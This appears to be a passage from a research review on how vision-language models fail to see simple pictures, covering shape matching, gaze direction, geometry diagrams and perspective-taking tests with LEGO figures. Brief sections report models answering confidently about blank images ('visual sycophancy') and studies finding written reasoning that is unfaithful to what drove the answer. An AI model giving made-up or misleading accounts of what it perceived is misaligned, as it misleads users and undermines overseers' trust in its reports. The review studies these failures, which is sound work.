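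One explanation for the gap is that models turn what they see into words and then reason with the words. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the same shape in two pictures, choosing from four options. Some shapes had common names, such as a star or a circle, and others were random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, matched the named shapes up to 97% of the time but the squiggles only 29%, close to chance. Directly comparing the model's internal numbers for the squiggles gave the right match 74% of the time. A larger version of the model got 57% of the squiggles right when it answered at once but 38% when it reasoned step by step, apparently because it made up misleading descriptions. Teaching models arbitrary names for new shapes removed much of the gap.

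### Scores below chance with nobody in the picture

Claude 3 Sonnet counted overlapping pentagons correctly in about nine of 480 trials (1.87%), which covered 240 pictures with two wordings of the question. Guessing among the five possible counts would have scored 20%. The task doesn't require the model to consider another viewer's perspective, and the model did well when the pentagons didn't overlap, so its low score came from a failure to see.

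So a model that misreads a picture may favor some answers over others, whereas the below-chance argument assumes that it guesses evenly. The chance level of 20% also assumes that the model chooses only from the numbers five to nine. The task did not require Claude 3 Sonnet to do this, and a model that consistently counts four pentagons, or ten, will score zero.

Fixed answer options do not remove the problem. In the study by Fu and colleagues, one task asked models to match parts with the same function, and guessing evenly among the four options would have scored 25%. Given a blank picture, the models built on the four encoders scored only 15% to 17%, probably because the language model tends to choose certain letters and those letters were seldom right.

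*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three commercial models 51 tests of seeing, many of which clinicians use with patients. GPT-4o scored below chance on five, Gemini 1.5 Pro on four and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three. Only 12 of the 153 results were below chance, and a few of those may have been bad luck. But luck is a poor explanation for all three models scoring below chance on the same two tests, which involved matching shapes with hidden contours and shapes partly covered by something else.

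### Familiar things with one detail changed

Gemini answered "five" for almost any number of circles, which suggests that a model may recognise a picture and then answer from memory. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested this by changing one detail in pictures of familiar things. They gave birds a third leg and dogs a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed a piece from a chessboard. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs, stripes or pieces.

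The models got every question right on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% and counted the legs correctly for 1.0% of the birds and 2.5% of the mammals. Vo and colleagues also measured the "bias rate", or how often a model gave the usual number, such as two legs for a bird, to distinguish recall from ordinary miscounting. Counting egocentric errors serves the same purpose in a perspective-taking test.

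Accuracy rose by 21 points when the researchers removed the background and left the altered object in place. The extra leg or stripe was just as visible with the background, so the model could have counted it in many of those pictures. Adding the name of the brand or animal to the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports related errors with optical illusions, where many models gave the textbook answer even after the researchers had changed the picture to make that answer wrong.

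Models can also form an expectation from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots in a cell rose steadily from the edge to the centre, then changed one cell. The models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern. They could not have memorised these grids, because the researchers had just invented them.

### Bongard problems

Counting and matching require a model to see one thing at a time, but a Bongard problem requires it to see several pictures and work out what they have in common. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published this kind of puzzle in 1970. Each problem has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right. All the drawings on the left follow a rule that none on the right follow. For example, the left side might show triangles and the right side quadrilaterals. The solver has to state the rule for each side.

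*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 100 of these puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31 and GPT-4o 25. Of the 20 people whose answers the researchers analysed, the best solved 68. When the models could choose from ten pairs of rules, o1 got 91 right and GPT-4o 68. That format is much easier because a model can eliminate wrong rules without being able to come up with the right one.

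To find out whether the models had failed to see or to reason, the researchers told them both rules and asked which one each of the 12 drawings followed. No model classified all 12 correctly in more than 30 of the 100 puzzles. The researchers concluded that perception was a key problem. But the standard was strict, since a model that classifies each drawing correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 12 right in only 28% of puzzles.

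Some individual errors are more informative than the total score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o almost always answered "clockwise" when shown spirals, whichever way the spirals turned. In another puzzle, each drawing shows a notched shape with a small circle near the notch, and the rule depends on which side of the notch the circle is on. The models' answers mostly depended on whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole drawing. This resembles an egocentric error, because the answer fits the viewer's left and right instead of the shape's. A model that makes this mistake with a notch may also make it with a person, and the cause would then be a general difficulty with spatial relations, not a failure to think about another mind.

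The results also complicate the use of control questions. By a slightly different count, o1 solved 44 puzzles in at least two of three attempts, but only 14 of those were puzzles where it also classified every drawing correctly and included the right rule when asked to suggest possible ones. It must often have found the rule from an overall impression of the drawings, or remembered the puzzles, which have been in print since 1970. So a model can fail a control question about a picture and still answer the main question correctly. Some models also failed to solve a puzzle even though they classified all 12 drawings correctly and suggested the right rule.

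### Scores in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (April 2025) announced that o3 and o4-mini could crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning about it. Vo and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 90% on BlindTest for the two models with these tools. Cropping makes a small gap larger, much as moving the shapes apart did in the original study. OpenAI acknowledged that the models still made basic perceptual mistakes.

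In 2026, Qwen, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, published scores for several models on BlindTest and on BabyVision, a newer and harder test of basic seeing.

| Model | BlindTest | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9% | 44.6% (34.8% without tools) |

Larger models did not do much better on BabyVision. A table from Alibaba Cloud gives 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, 34.4% for GPT-5.2, 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 52.3% for the largest Qwen3.5 model.

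The best models got only about 3% of BlindTest questions wrong, but about half of BabyVision's. One possible reason is that the BlindTest images have been public since 2024 and are easy to generate, so developers can train models on similar ones. Simple networks can master such tasks when trained on them directly. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025), a network trained to match shapes scored 100% on a test where general models made many errors. Whatever the reason, a high score on BlindTest does not guarantee that a model sees other simple pictures well.

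Giving a model better tools does not always help either. *Give the Model a Finger* (October 2026) let models mark objects as they counted, as children do by pointing. One mid-range model could then count fifty dots exactly, where it had previously guessed. Most of the others did no better or did worse.

### Which theory-of-mind pictures are at risk

Gaze is the clearest example of a small detail that matters. If a face is 100 pixels wide and the eyes turn 15 degrees to one side while the head stays still, each iris moves only about two pixels. The narrowest gap between circles in BlindTest was about three pixels in the smallest images, and models often got those wrong. Many encoders cut a picture into patches 14 pixels wide, so both eyes may fit into a few patches. Gaze directions also have no exact everyday names, which could make them harder for a model to read out if Shahgir and colleagues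 are right. A model may therefore fail to say what someone is looking at even if it understands that people see what they look at.

A model may misread a picture when an object stands partly behind a screen or another person, and such overlap is common in pictures designed to show that someone's view is blocked. It may also miscount the rows in a grid with many empty cells and assign an object to the wrong cell. If a picture closely resembles a famous experiment but differs in one detail, the model may give the answer that fits the original.

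Large, separate objects on a plain background are much less of a concern. Eppel and colleagues asked models which of three shapes matched a fourth, so guessing would score 33%. Models scored between 91% and 100% with white shapes on black, and between 90% and 99% when the shapes were also rotated. Scores fell to between 55% and 79% only when the shapes were rotated and both shape and background had changing textures. Most models should therefore find a large numeral on a plain table easy to read, as they did the symbols in Prunty and colleagues' controls. But the same picture can contain a detail that models may misread, such as which way the person faces.

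Testers can check a detail that a model may not see as Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did, by enlarging it or moving it away from its surroundings and asking the same question again. If a model names the right object once the eyes are three times as big, its earlier errors were failures to see. If the errors remain, the eyes' small size probably did not cause them, but the model may still be failing to use what its encoder recorded.

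## Mathematics problems split into a seeing test and a reasoning test

Geometry problems provide the most explicit separation of seeing from reasoning. In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built the MathLens benchmark from 926 textbook-style problems. They started from an existing collection that lists every fact in each diagram in a formal language. They used each list to produce a new diagram, a text version of the same facts, and about seven short questions, called probes. Each probe checks whether a model can read one fact from the diagram.

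### One problem and four kinds of error

In one of their examples, the diagram marks angle DFB of a triangle as 65°. Suppose it also marks sides BF and DF as equal, and the problem is to find angle BDF. The equal sides meet at F, so the angles at B and D are both (180° − 65°)/2 = 57.5°. One probe might be to ask the model whether the 65° angle is DFB or DBF. The text version would state the angle and the equal sides in words, so a model could solve the problem without seeing the diagram.

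Suppose a model is given the diagram and answers "65°". It may have misread the 65° label as belonging to the angle at B, in which case its reasoning was sound, because the angles at B and D are equal. Or it may have read the label correctly and then picked the wrong pair of equal angles. Chung and colleagues classify the error using the model's answers to the probes and the text version.

| Probes | Text version | Error class |
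|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong | Wrong | Perception and reasoning |
| At least one wrong | Right | Perception |
| All right | Wrong | Reasoning |
| All right | Right | Multimodal-specific |

In a multimodal-specific error, the model can read every fact when asked about it and can solve the problem from the text, but it fails when it has to do both at once. It may not have read those facts while working on the problem, or may have read them and not used them.

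Some of these errors are probably misreadings that the probes did not detect. Each probe has two options, so a model that cannot read a fact still has an even chance of picking the right one. If it then solves the text version, its error counts as multimodal-specific. Chung and colleagues also tried probes with four options. Their main conclusions held, but weaker models showed stronger biases toward certain positions and wrong options, so they kept two options.

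Small reading errors also add up. OpenAI's o3 scored between 92.8% and 100% on every type of probe. If a model reads each fact with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it will get all seven right on about 70% of problems. A model can therefore average well on control questions and still misread something in many pictures, so testers need to check the controls for each picture separately. On the problems themselves, o3 scored 74.5% with text and 61.4% with the new diagrams.

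### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for right answers. Chung and colleagues compared models before and after this training, most of them based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. The training mainly reduced the number of problems on which a model failed both the probes and the text version. But on many of those problems, the trained models made multimodal-specific errors instead of answering correctly.

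By contrast, training one model, Revisual-R1, on written reasoning without pictures raised its score on the text version from 38.9% to 62.3%, but its score on diagrams only from 33.2% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning then added 1.5 points on text and 6.6 on diagrams. The models compared came from other groups and differed in their training data as well as their training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the method.

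The text-only training also raised Revisual-R1's accuracy on probes about the size of angles from 68.1% to 82.3%. Chung and colleagues think part of such gains comes from self-correction, because "Wait" and "But wait" appeared more often in answers that were wrong before training and right afterward. The probes therefore measure some reasoning as well as seeing, since a model that reasons better can sometimes recover from a first misreading.

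### Sorting errors by reading the model's reasoning

Researchers more often explain errors by reading what the model wrote before its answer. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 200 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which they had trained with reinforcement learning. They attributed 67.0% of the errors to perception, such as attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 sort the 308 errors that Qwen2.5-VL-7B made on 1,000 questions from MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics questions. GPT-5 attributed 51.3% to perception. Both models are small, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

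The written reasoning may also not show what caused the error. The model in the triangle example may have settled on 65° first and then described the diagram to fit, writing "angle DBF is 65°". A reader would call this a perception error. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites several studies of such after-the-fact justification, and one that found a "seeing but lying" pattern, in which models did well on perception but their written reasoning was unfaithful. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives examples where the reasoning misdescribes the picture but reaches the right answer.

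An answer labelled as a perception error can also involve a second fault. Wang and colleagues developed a training method that rewards a model for relying on the picture, then tested the resulting model on 60 questions where a model with ordinary training had made perception errors. The new model answered 41% correctly, made another perception error on 24%, and made a different kind of error on a further 25%. Better seeing alone would not have been enough for that last group.

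Tu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors only from 308 to 299 and left the share attributed to perception almost unchanged, whereas Chung and colleagues found that it improved perception. The results are hard to compare because GPT-5 gave each error one label, while MathLens tests seeing and reasoning separately, and because MathVista also includes charts and photographs.

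Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tested the causes of errors without relying on the models' written reasoning. For the questions a model had got wrong, they gave it a stronger model's description of the picture and counted how many it then got right. They also had the stronger model answer from the weaker model's description. On MathVista, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning did for all four models tested, which fits Tu and colleagues' result.

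But the comparison favoured perception, because each error had four chances to be corrected by better seeing and only two by better reasoning. Yang and colleagues used two stronger models, and the weaker model answered from each one's description twice, once with the picture and once without. They also found that, across 17 benchmarks, reinforcement learning tended to help less where better descriptions corrected more of the errors.

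### Right answers from misread pictures

MathLens sorts wrong answers, but a model can also misread a picture and still answer correctly. For *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) collected 150 pictures from IQ-style puzzles. Each came with a reasoning question, such as which shape completes a pattern, and they added a simpler question about something visible, such as how many triangles the picture contains. Models sometimes answered the reasoning question correctly but the visual one wrongly.

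The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 41% of the reasoning questions right, or about 62. Kanade and Ganu read the reasoning behind these right answers and found perception errors in 29.0% of them, about 18. Some of those 18 may have been lucky guesses, and others may not have depended on the detail that the model misread. Only 54.8% of the right answers had reasoning with no errors. These figures have the same weakness as other labels based on written reasoning, but the separate questions about the pictures do not.

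The main *Do You See Me* benchmark has 2,612 questions that test only seeing, such as counting shapes or finding a pattern against a busy background. Seven people averaged 96.49%, while the best of the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, averaged about 50%. Kanade and Ganu set the range of difficulty by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often, so the size of the gap partly reflects that choice. The people also practised on seven examples before each task.

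### Blank pictures and "visual sycophancy"

A model may also fail to use a picture even though its internal numbers register what is there. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, studied an extreme case by replacing pictures with plain black images. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions each, which made 9,000 pairs of a model and a question, and checked each pair in three stages:

1. Does the black image make sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable? To pass, at least one such sentence had to become about 4.5 times as likely per token (a word or part of a word), on average.
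2. Does the black image change the probabilities of the words in the model's answer? Hong and Quan measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
3. Does the model refuse to answer or point out that the image is blank, or does it answer as if it could see a picture?

| Result | Hong and Quan's name | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
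| Fails stage 1 | Perceptual blindness | 5.6% |
| Passes stage 1, fails stage 2 | Language shortcut | 18.6% |
| Passes both, then answers anyway | Visual sycophancy | 28.1% |
| Passes both, then refuses | Robust refusal | 47.8% |

"Sycophancy" here means only giving the kind of answer a user would expect even though the picture is missing. The word usually means telling people what they want to hear, but nobody put pressure on the models in this test. Pixtral-12B gave such answers in 71.8% of pairs and Qwen3-VL-32B in 0.9%.

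Hong and Quan also trained linear probes on the models' activations, and the probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy. So a failure to distinguish the two does not explain the models' made-up answers. But the probes do not show that the models used this information, or that their activations would contain the right answer if the image were real.

Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9%. Hong and Quan had counted a case as sycophancy if the model's own response was more probable than a standard refusal. A model's own response is almost always more probable, even when it is itself a refusal. They corrected the test and withdrew the claim that sycophancy dominates. The new figure still depends on the second-stage threshold, and ranges from 14.7% to 35.8% across the settings they tried.

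With the real pictures, models answered 69.9% of the questions in the 28.1% group correctly, close to the overall 71.3%, so the 28.1% is not a share of wrong answers either. The result shows how models respond to a blank image, which may differ from how they respond when they misread a real picture. It does add to the doubts about written reasoning. Two people who were not told the categories coded what a sample of the responses said. Their codes agreed for 25 of the visual sycophancy cases in the sample, and in 20 of these the text gave no sign that the image was blank.

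### Changing one fact in the picture

Comparing a model's answers for a real picture and a blank one can make the model seem to use the image better than it does. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pig with an added leg, one of the altered animals from Vo and colleagues. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same count for the altered pig as for the original, but a different answer for a grey image. The different answer suggests that the model was using the picture, but it was probably using it only to recognise a pig.

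Ding and colleagues asked the model to draw a box around each leg, and the boxes included the new leg. Across 332 altered pictures, the model drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% but gave the right count for only 4.2%. When a sentence stated the count, the model answered every question correctly, though that test required almost no reasoning. So on about a quarter of the pictures, the model located everything it had to count and still answered wrongly. On most of the others, the boxes were also wrong, which points to a failure to see.

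### What a theory-of-mind test would need to copy

A test with a numeral on a table could use the same design as MathLens. The test's makers would list the facts that determine the answer, such as which numeral is on the table, which way up it is, and where the figure stands and faces. They would then produce the picture, the probes and a text version from that list. The text should describe the scene without stating what the figure sees, since that would give away the answer.

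If a model answers all the probes correctly but gives the camera's view for both the picture and the text, that would be good evidence that it cannot work out the figure's view. If it fails only with the picture, the problem lies in getting the facts from the picture or in using them.

Testers could also make pairs of pictures that differ in one fact, as Ding and colleagues did. Moving the figure from the far side of the table to the camera's side changes the right answer from 9 to 6. Testers can ask the model to draw a box around the figure in both pictures. If the box moves but the answer stays at "6", the model has located the figure but has not used its position. The box does not show whether the model knows which way the figure faces, so that needs a separate test.

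The answer key needs checking too. Chung and colleagues discarded 44% of their candidate problems, mostly because the diagrams were faulty or unclear, and also dropped any problem where a human annotator disagreed with the key. Such checking is fairly easy in geometry because a formal list can contain every relevant fact. They also built a smaller set with photographs and other kinds of pictures, but kept only 107 of about 2,000 problems, partly because they could not always list the needed facts completely and unambiguously. Makers of theory-of-mind tests would face the same difficulty with photographs of people, especially when asking what someone intends.

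## Where is the person looking? A study in which most models scored at chance

A model often has to see where a person in a picture is looking before it can work out what they know or want. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this step on its own in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*. They photographed a person sitting at a table with two to four objects and asked 111 vision-language models which object the person was looking at. Ninety-four did not score significantly above chance.

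### The photographs and the chance level

The first set had 900 photographs of two actresses. The researchers varied the number of objects on the table, used three different spacings between them, and placed the camera in front of the actress or to her left or right. The answer options were the names of the objects, in random order.

A guesser is right half the time with two objects, a third of the time with three and a quarter of the time with four. The average over the 900 photographs is about 42%, which is the chance level. Equal numbers of photographs with two, three and four objects would give only 36%. To reach 42%, at least about half the photographs must have shown only two objects. A mix of 60%, 20% and 20%, for example, gives 0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 25% = 41.7%.

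A guesser's score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a model needed to score roughly 45% to count as better than chance. A model that could read the person's gaze in 5% of the photographs and guessed on the rest would average just under 45%, and would fail the test more often than not. Some of the 94 models may therefore have had a slight ability to read gaze. If all 111 models had been guessing, about three would still have passed by luck.

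People averaged 89%, but their scores fell from 94% with two objects to 88% with three and 76% with four, so the task was not trivial for them. *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2026) reports 59 participants, who saw 45 photographs each, but its project page lists 65. The project page also reports that OpenAI's o1, one of the seven best models, scored 50%. A model that read the gaze correctly in about 14% of the photographs and guessed on the rest would get that score.

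An earlier conference paper on the same 111 models, *Can Vision Language Models Follow Human Gaze?* (2025), reported that 20 of them beat chance, three more than in the later paper. The earlier paper left out answers that nobody could match to an option, whereas the later one counted them as wrong. The later paper also used a two-sided test, which requires a higher score than a one-sided test, while the earlier one does not specify which it used. Either difference could have moved three borderline models below the threshold, but neither paper explains the change.

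### What the chance scores leave open

A model that spreads its answers almost evenly over the objects, regardless of which one the person is looking at, may have extracted no information about gaze from the image. Or it may have encoded the direction of the eyes but failed to use it, which would be a readout failure. Or it may not have interpreted the task as choosing by gaze, in which case it could fail even with perfect vision.

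The prompts could also have contributed to the chance-level scores. All 12 wordings in this round included the instruction that the model "might select randomly" if it didn't know the answer. A model that leaned only weakly toward the right answer could have guessed at random instead. Zhang and colleagues later compared this wording with milder ones and found no significant difference, but they tested only five of the strongest models, not those at chance.

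### Making the task harder in steps

The researchers then studied those five models more closely: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GLM-4V-9B and InternLM-XComposer2. They showed each model the 900 photographs repeatedly, with different wordings of the question, to find out what made it succeed or fail.

Spacing is useful for this because it should affect only a model that follows the person's gaze, at least roughly. Suppose two objects are 40 degrees apart as seen from where the person sits, so the midpoint is 20 degrees from each. A model that misjudges the gaze by 15 degrees will still pick the right object. If the objects are only 20 degrees apart, the same error can lead it to pick the wrong one. A model that picks the most eye-catching object, or the one with the most familiar name, should do about equally well at either spacing.

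Zhang and colleagues measured these effects with mixed-effects logistic regression. If p is the probability of a right answer, the regression has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + effects of spacing, number of objects, camera view and actress + adjustment for the photograph + adjustment for the wording

p / (1 − p) is the odds of a right answer. The adjustments account for the fact that some photographs or wordings are easier than others for reasons the researchers did not control, so repeated answers to one photograph are not treated as independent. The table converts the researchers' estimates for spacing into changes in the odds.

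| Test-taker | Change in the odds of a right answer per step closer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −51% | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −37% | 0.001 |
| GLM-4V-9B | −52% | 0.004 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | −48% | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −26% | 0.150 |
| People | −73% | below 0.001 |

Four of the five models clearly did worse as the objects moved closer together, so they were using something in the picture that related to the person's gaze. Qwen also did worse, but that could have been luck. All five did worse with more objects, which would happen even if they were guessing. GPT-4o scored 8 to 10 points above chance whether there were two, three or four objects.

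The wording of the question made little difference. For Gemini and Qwen, the variance between wordings was 0.025 and 0.036, compared with 16 and 19 between photographs, and the final regressions for the other three models had no term for wording. The choice of objects had no detectable effect either. Both people and four of the models did worse with one actress than with the other.

The large variance between photographs means that a model usually got a given photograph right every time or wrong every time. For front views of one actress with average spacing, the GPT-4o regression predicts about 98% accuracy on a photograph one standard deviation easier than average and about 10% on a photograph one standard deviation harder. Random guessing on each attempt would not produce this pattern. A consistent bias toward one object might, but it would not explain the effect of spacing.

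No such analysis exists for the 94 models at chance. Scoring them only on photographs with the most widely spaced objects would have been a simple way to look for a weak ability that the harder photographs may have hidden.

### Turning the eyes without the head

The conference paper concluded that the results looked like those of "an imperfect but meaningful gaze inference algorithm". But people usually turn their heads towards what they look at, and a model that followed only the head would also do worse when the objects were close together. The results for different camera angles hint that the models were following the head. From the side, the eyes are harder to read, but the direction of the head is still easy to see. People found side views much harder, while none of the five models showed a significant difference.

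To separate the two cues, Zhang and colleagues took 1,360 new photographs of a man. In some he faced the object he was looking at. In others he moved only his eyes to look at another object. In a third group he turned his head however he liked. They tested GPT-4o and InternLM again, along with three newer models, including GPT-5.2, and showed each photograph 16 times.

The researchers also tested Gaze-LLE, a specialised system that marks where a person in a picture is looking. Ryan, Bati and colleagues (*Gaze-LLE*, 2024) built it by training a small network on the output of DINOv2, an encoder they left unchanged. The table gives accuracy on the photographs in which the man turned his head freely. The figures for people come from the earlier photographs, which the researchers considered about equally hard.

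| Test-taker | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

GPT-5.2 got 45% right when the head and eyes pointed to the same object, but 28% when they pointed to different ones. When only the eyes changed within a set of photographs, it gave the same answer for every photograph in 58% of sets, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B effectively ignored the eyes, while GPT-4o and InternLM relied mainly on the head but gave the eyes some weight. They could not classify the fifth model, GLM-4.6V.

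The evidence for a head bias is good, but the bias explains only some of the errors. A model that followed the head perfectly would get nearly everything right when the head and eyes agreed. GPT-5.2 got more than half of the photographs wrong even when the head's direction was enough to give the answer, so it must often have misread that direction as well, or failed to connect it with the right object. It is also slightly too strong to say that GPT-5.2 ignored the eyes, because at the widest spacing its answers shifted a little as the eyes moved away from the head's direction (p = 0.028). The effect was not significant when averaged over all spacings (p = 0.054).

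Some models might have noticed the eyes but taken "looking at" to mean "facing". This is unlikely to be the main cause, because many prompts included instructions to focus on the eyes or trace the line of sight, and these hardly helped. Only InternLM's accuracy changed significantly, by less than one point. Listing the objects from left to right added no more than two points to any model's accuracy, so matching names to objects was probably not the difficulty.

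The small size of the eyes in the images cannot explain most of the gap between people and models. People answered well from images of the same size, 448 × 448 pixels. On a sample of 100 photographs, GPT-5.2 scored about 39% at that size, 34% at 896 × 896 and 39% at 1024 × 1024, although a sample this small could have hidden an improvement of several points.

Gaze-LLE's errors, like the miscounts of overlapping pentagons, could push a score below chance for purely visual reasons. One version got only 15.65% right when the man's head and eyes pointed to different objects. The model does not reason about anyone's beliefs, and it followed the wrong cue.

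### Missing from the encoder or unused

Zhang and colleagues think the head bias comes mainly from training data, because few pictures on the internet clearly show eyes looking in a different direction from the head. As a first test, they trained Gaze-LLE further on 70% of their own photographs. Its accuracy on held-out photographs rose from 15.65% to 34.15% when the head and eyes disagreed, and from 65.22% to 76.81% when the man turned his head freely. But the same three people appeared throughout, so part of the gain may come from learning their faces and the rooms. Gaze-LLE is also not a vision-language model, and a model that has to answer in words may have further problems.

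Ryan and colleagues had already found that Gaze-LLE worked about as well without a separate network for analysing the person's head. They concluded that the encoder's output already contained the needed features. But their photographs mostly showed everyday scenes, where the head and surroundings often reveal the gaze target, so the result does not show that the encoder captured the eyes in detail.

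Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LookAnything*, trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B on about 303,000 questions about gaze, and its average score on multiple-choice questions rose from 46.5% to 85.2%. When they trained everything except the image encoder, it reached 77.4%. So about four-fifths of the improvement was possible without changing the encoder, which suggests that the original model failed to use a good deal of information it already had. Some of the gain could also come from learning which objects people usually look at. Tang and colleagues emphasise the remaining fifth, which they attribute to details that the original encoder did not capture well enough, such as the orientation of the eyes.

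### Newer models on everyday pictures

Models released in 2026 do better, but they were tested on different pictures. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) asked models to give the coordinates of the point where a person was looking. On 1,000 everyday photographs, the direction from the head to the predicted point was off by an average of 16.4 degrees for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.4 degrees for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A specialised gaze system was off by 11.0 degrees, as was a single human on the full set of photographs.

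Tang and colleagues tested 33 models in November 2026. One task was to say which of four directions a person was looking in, relative to the camera. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57.3% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 78.5%. On another task, choosing the description of what the person was looking at, they scored 51.0% and 60.9%. These models can clearly get some information about gaze from a picture. But everyday photographs rarely show the head and eyes pointing in different directions, so the scores do not show whether the newer models still have the head bias.

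### Perception or theory of mind?

Theory of mind, as defined for picture tests, includes working out what others see, so naming the object someone is looking at could count as a simple case of it. But a model can also answer by extending a line from the eyes to the nearest object, as it would for an arrow or a torch, without representing the person as seeing anything. Zhang and colleagues treat recognising gaze direction as a "stepping stone" and list perspective taking and inferring intentions among the skills that build on it.

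How to interpret the 94 models' scores depends on whether reading gaze is part of theory of mind or perception. If it is part of theory of mind, the scores are evidence that the models lack one of its most basic parts. If it is perception, the scores are little evidence of how the models reason about minds, and gaze is a visual confound in any test that depends on it. Suppose a woman faces a cake but glances sideways at an apple, and the question is which one she wants. A model that judges her gaze by the direction of her head will answer the cake, even if it has learned that people often look at what they want.

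For diagnosing errors, it makes more sense to count gaze direction as perception, like the way a figure faces, because a tester can state either in words. If a model gets wrong what a woman wants, but answers correctly that she wants the apple once it is told she is looking at it, its first mistake was probably about her gaze.

Wang and colleagues found signs that locating gaze and judging its social meaning are separate abilities. Step-by-step prompts with worked examples reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's error in locating gaze from 48.5 to 30.7 degrees, but did not help it judge whether two people were looking at each other or sharing attention. General models were also much closer to specialised systems on these social questions than on locating gaze. The researchers suggest that knowledge of social situations may make up for imprecise geometry. If so, a model can give the right answer about two people's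 relationship without reading their gaze accurately.

*GazeCoT* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the test with the apple. It used a separate gaze system to draw a line from a person's face to the point they were looking at, and added a written description of what was there. This raised accuracy at recognising the target by 25 percentage points. It also raised accuracy by 10 points on a set of harder social questions, some of which involved theory of mind, so misread gaze probably caused some of the earlier errors on those questions. It is uncertain how many, because the description also gave the model details of the object that it might otherwise have missed.

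## Toy figures: seven questions about the same picture

A toy figure's whole body shows which way it faces, whereas eyes take up only a few pixels of a photograph. In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) photographed LEGO figures to find out where models begin to fail as questions progress from naming the things in a picture to working out what someone in it can see. Each of their 144 photographs shows one figure and one object, such as a dog or a chair. The researchers used nine figure-object pairs, placed the object in four positions around the figure, turned the figure towards or away from it, and photographed each arrangement from surface level and from above.

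They asked seven questions about every photograph, each in a fresh conversation:

1. How many objects are there besides the figure?
2. How many figures are there?
3. Are the figure and the object on the same surface?
4. If the top of the image is north, in which compass direction does the object lie from the figure?
5. Which compass direction does the figure face?
6. Assuming the figure can see and its eyes are open, does it see the object?
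7. From the figure's perspective, where is the object (front, left, right or back)?

The question about seeing tests Level 1 perspective taking, and the last question tests Level 2. The models answered in their own words. Three research assistants independently wrote the answer key and agreed more than 99% of the time.

### Scoring and baselines

Some photographs have two acceptable answers. If a figure faces northeast, the answer key contains both "north" and "east". An answer's score is the fraction of its parts that are in the key, so "northeast" earns half a point when the key contains only "north". An answer loses no points for leaving out a part, and "north" alone earns a full point when the key contains both directions.

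Góral and colleagues compared the models with random guessing. On the question of which way the figure faces, 83% of the photographs have one acceptable direction out of four and 17% have two, so random guessing would be right about 29% of the time (0.83 × 25% + 0.17 × 50%).

A model that cannot read the picture may also give the same answer every time. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) therefore reports a "best-constant" baseline, the score from always giving the answer that is most often correct. The supplement to *Beyond Recognition* lists how often each answer is correct, so readers can calculate the same baseline for the toy figures.

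| Question | Random guess | Best constant | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 33% | 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| Compass direction of the object | 34% | 35% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 83.3% | 79.9% |
| Which way the figure faces | 29% | 42% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 41.7% | 29.9% |
| Whether it sees the object | 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 59.0% | 48.6% | 38.9% |
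| Where the object is from its view | 32% | 50% | 59.0% | 39.6% | 30.2% | 34.0% |

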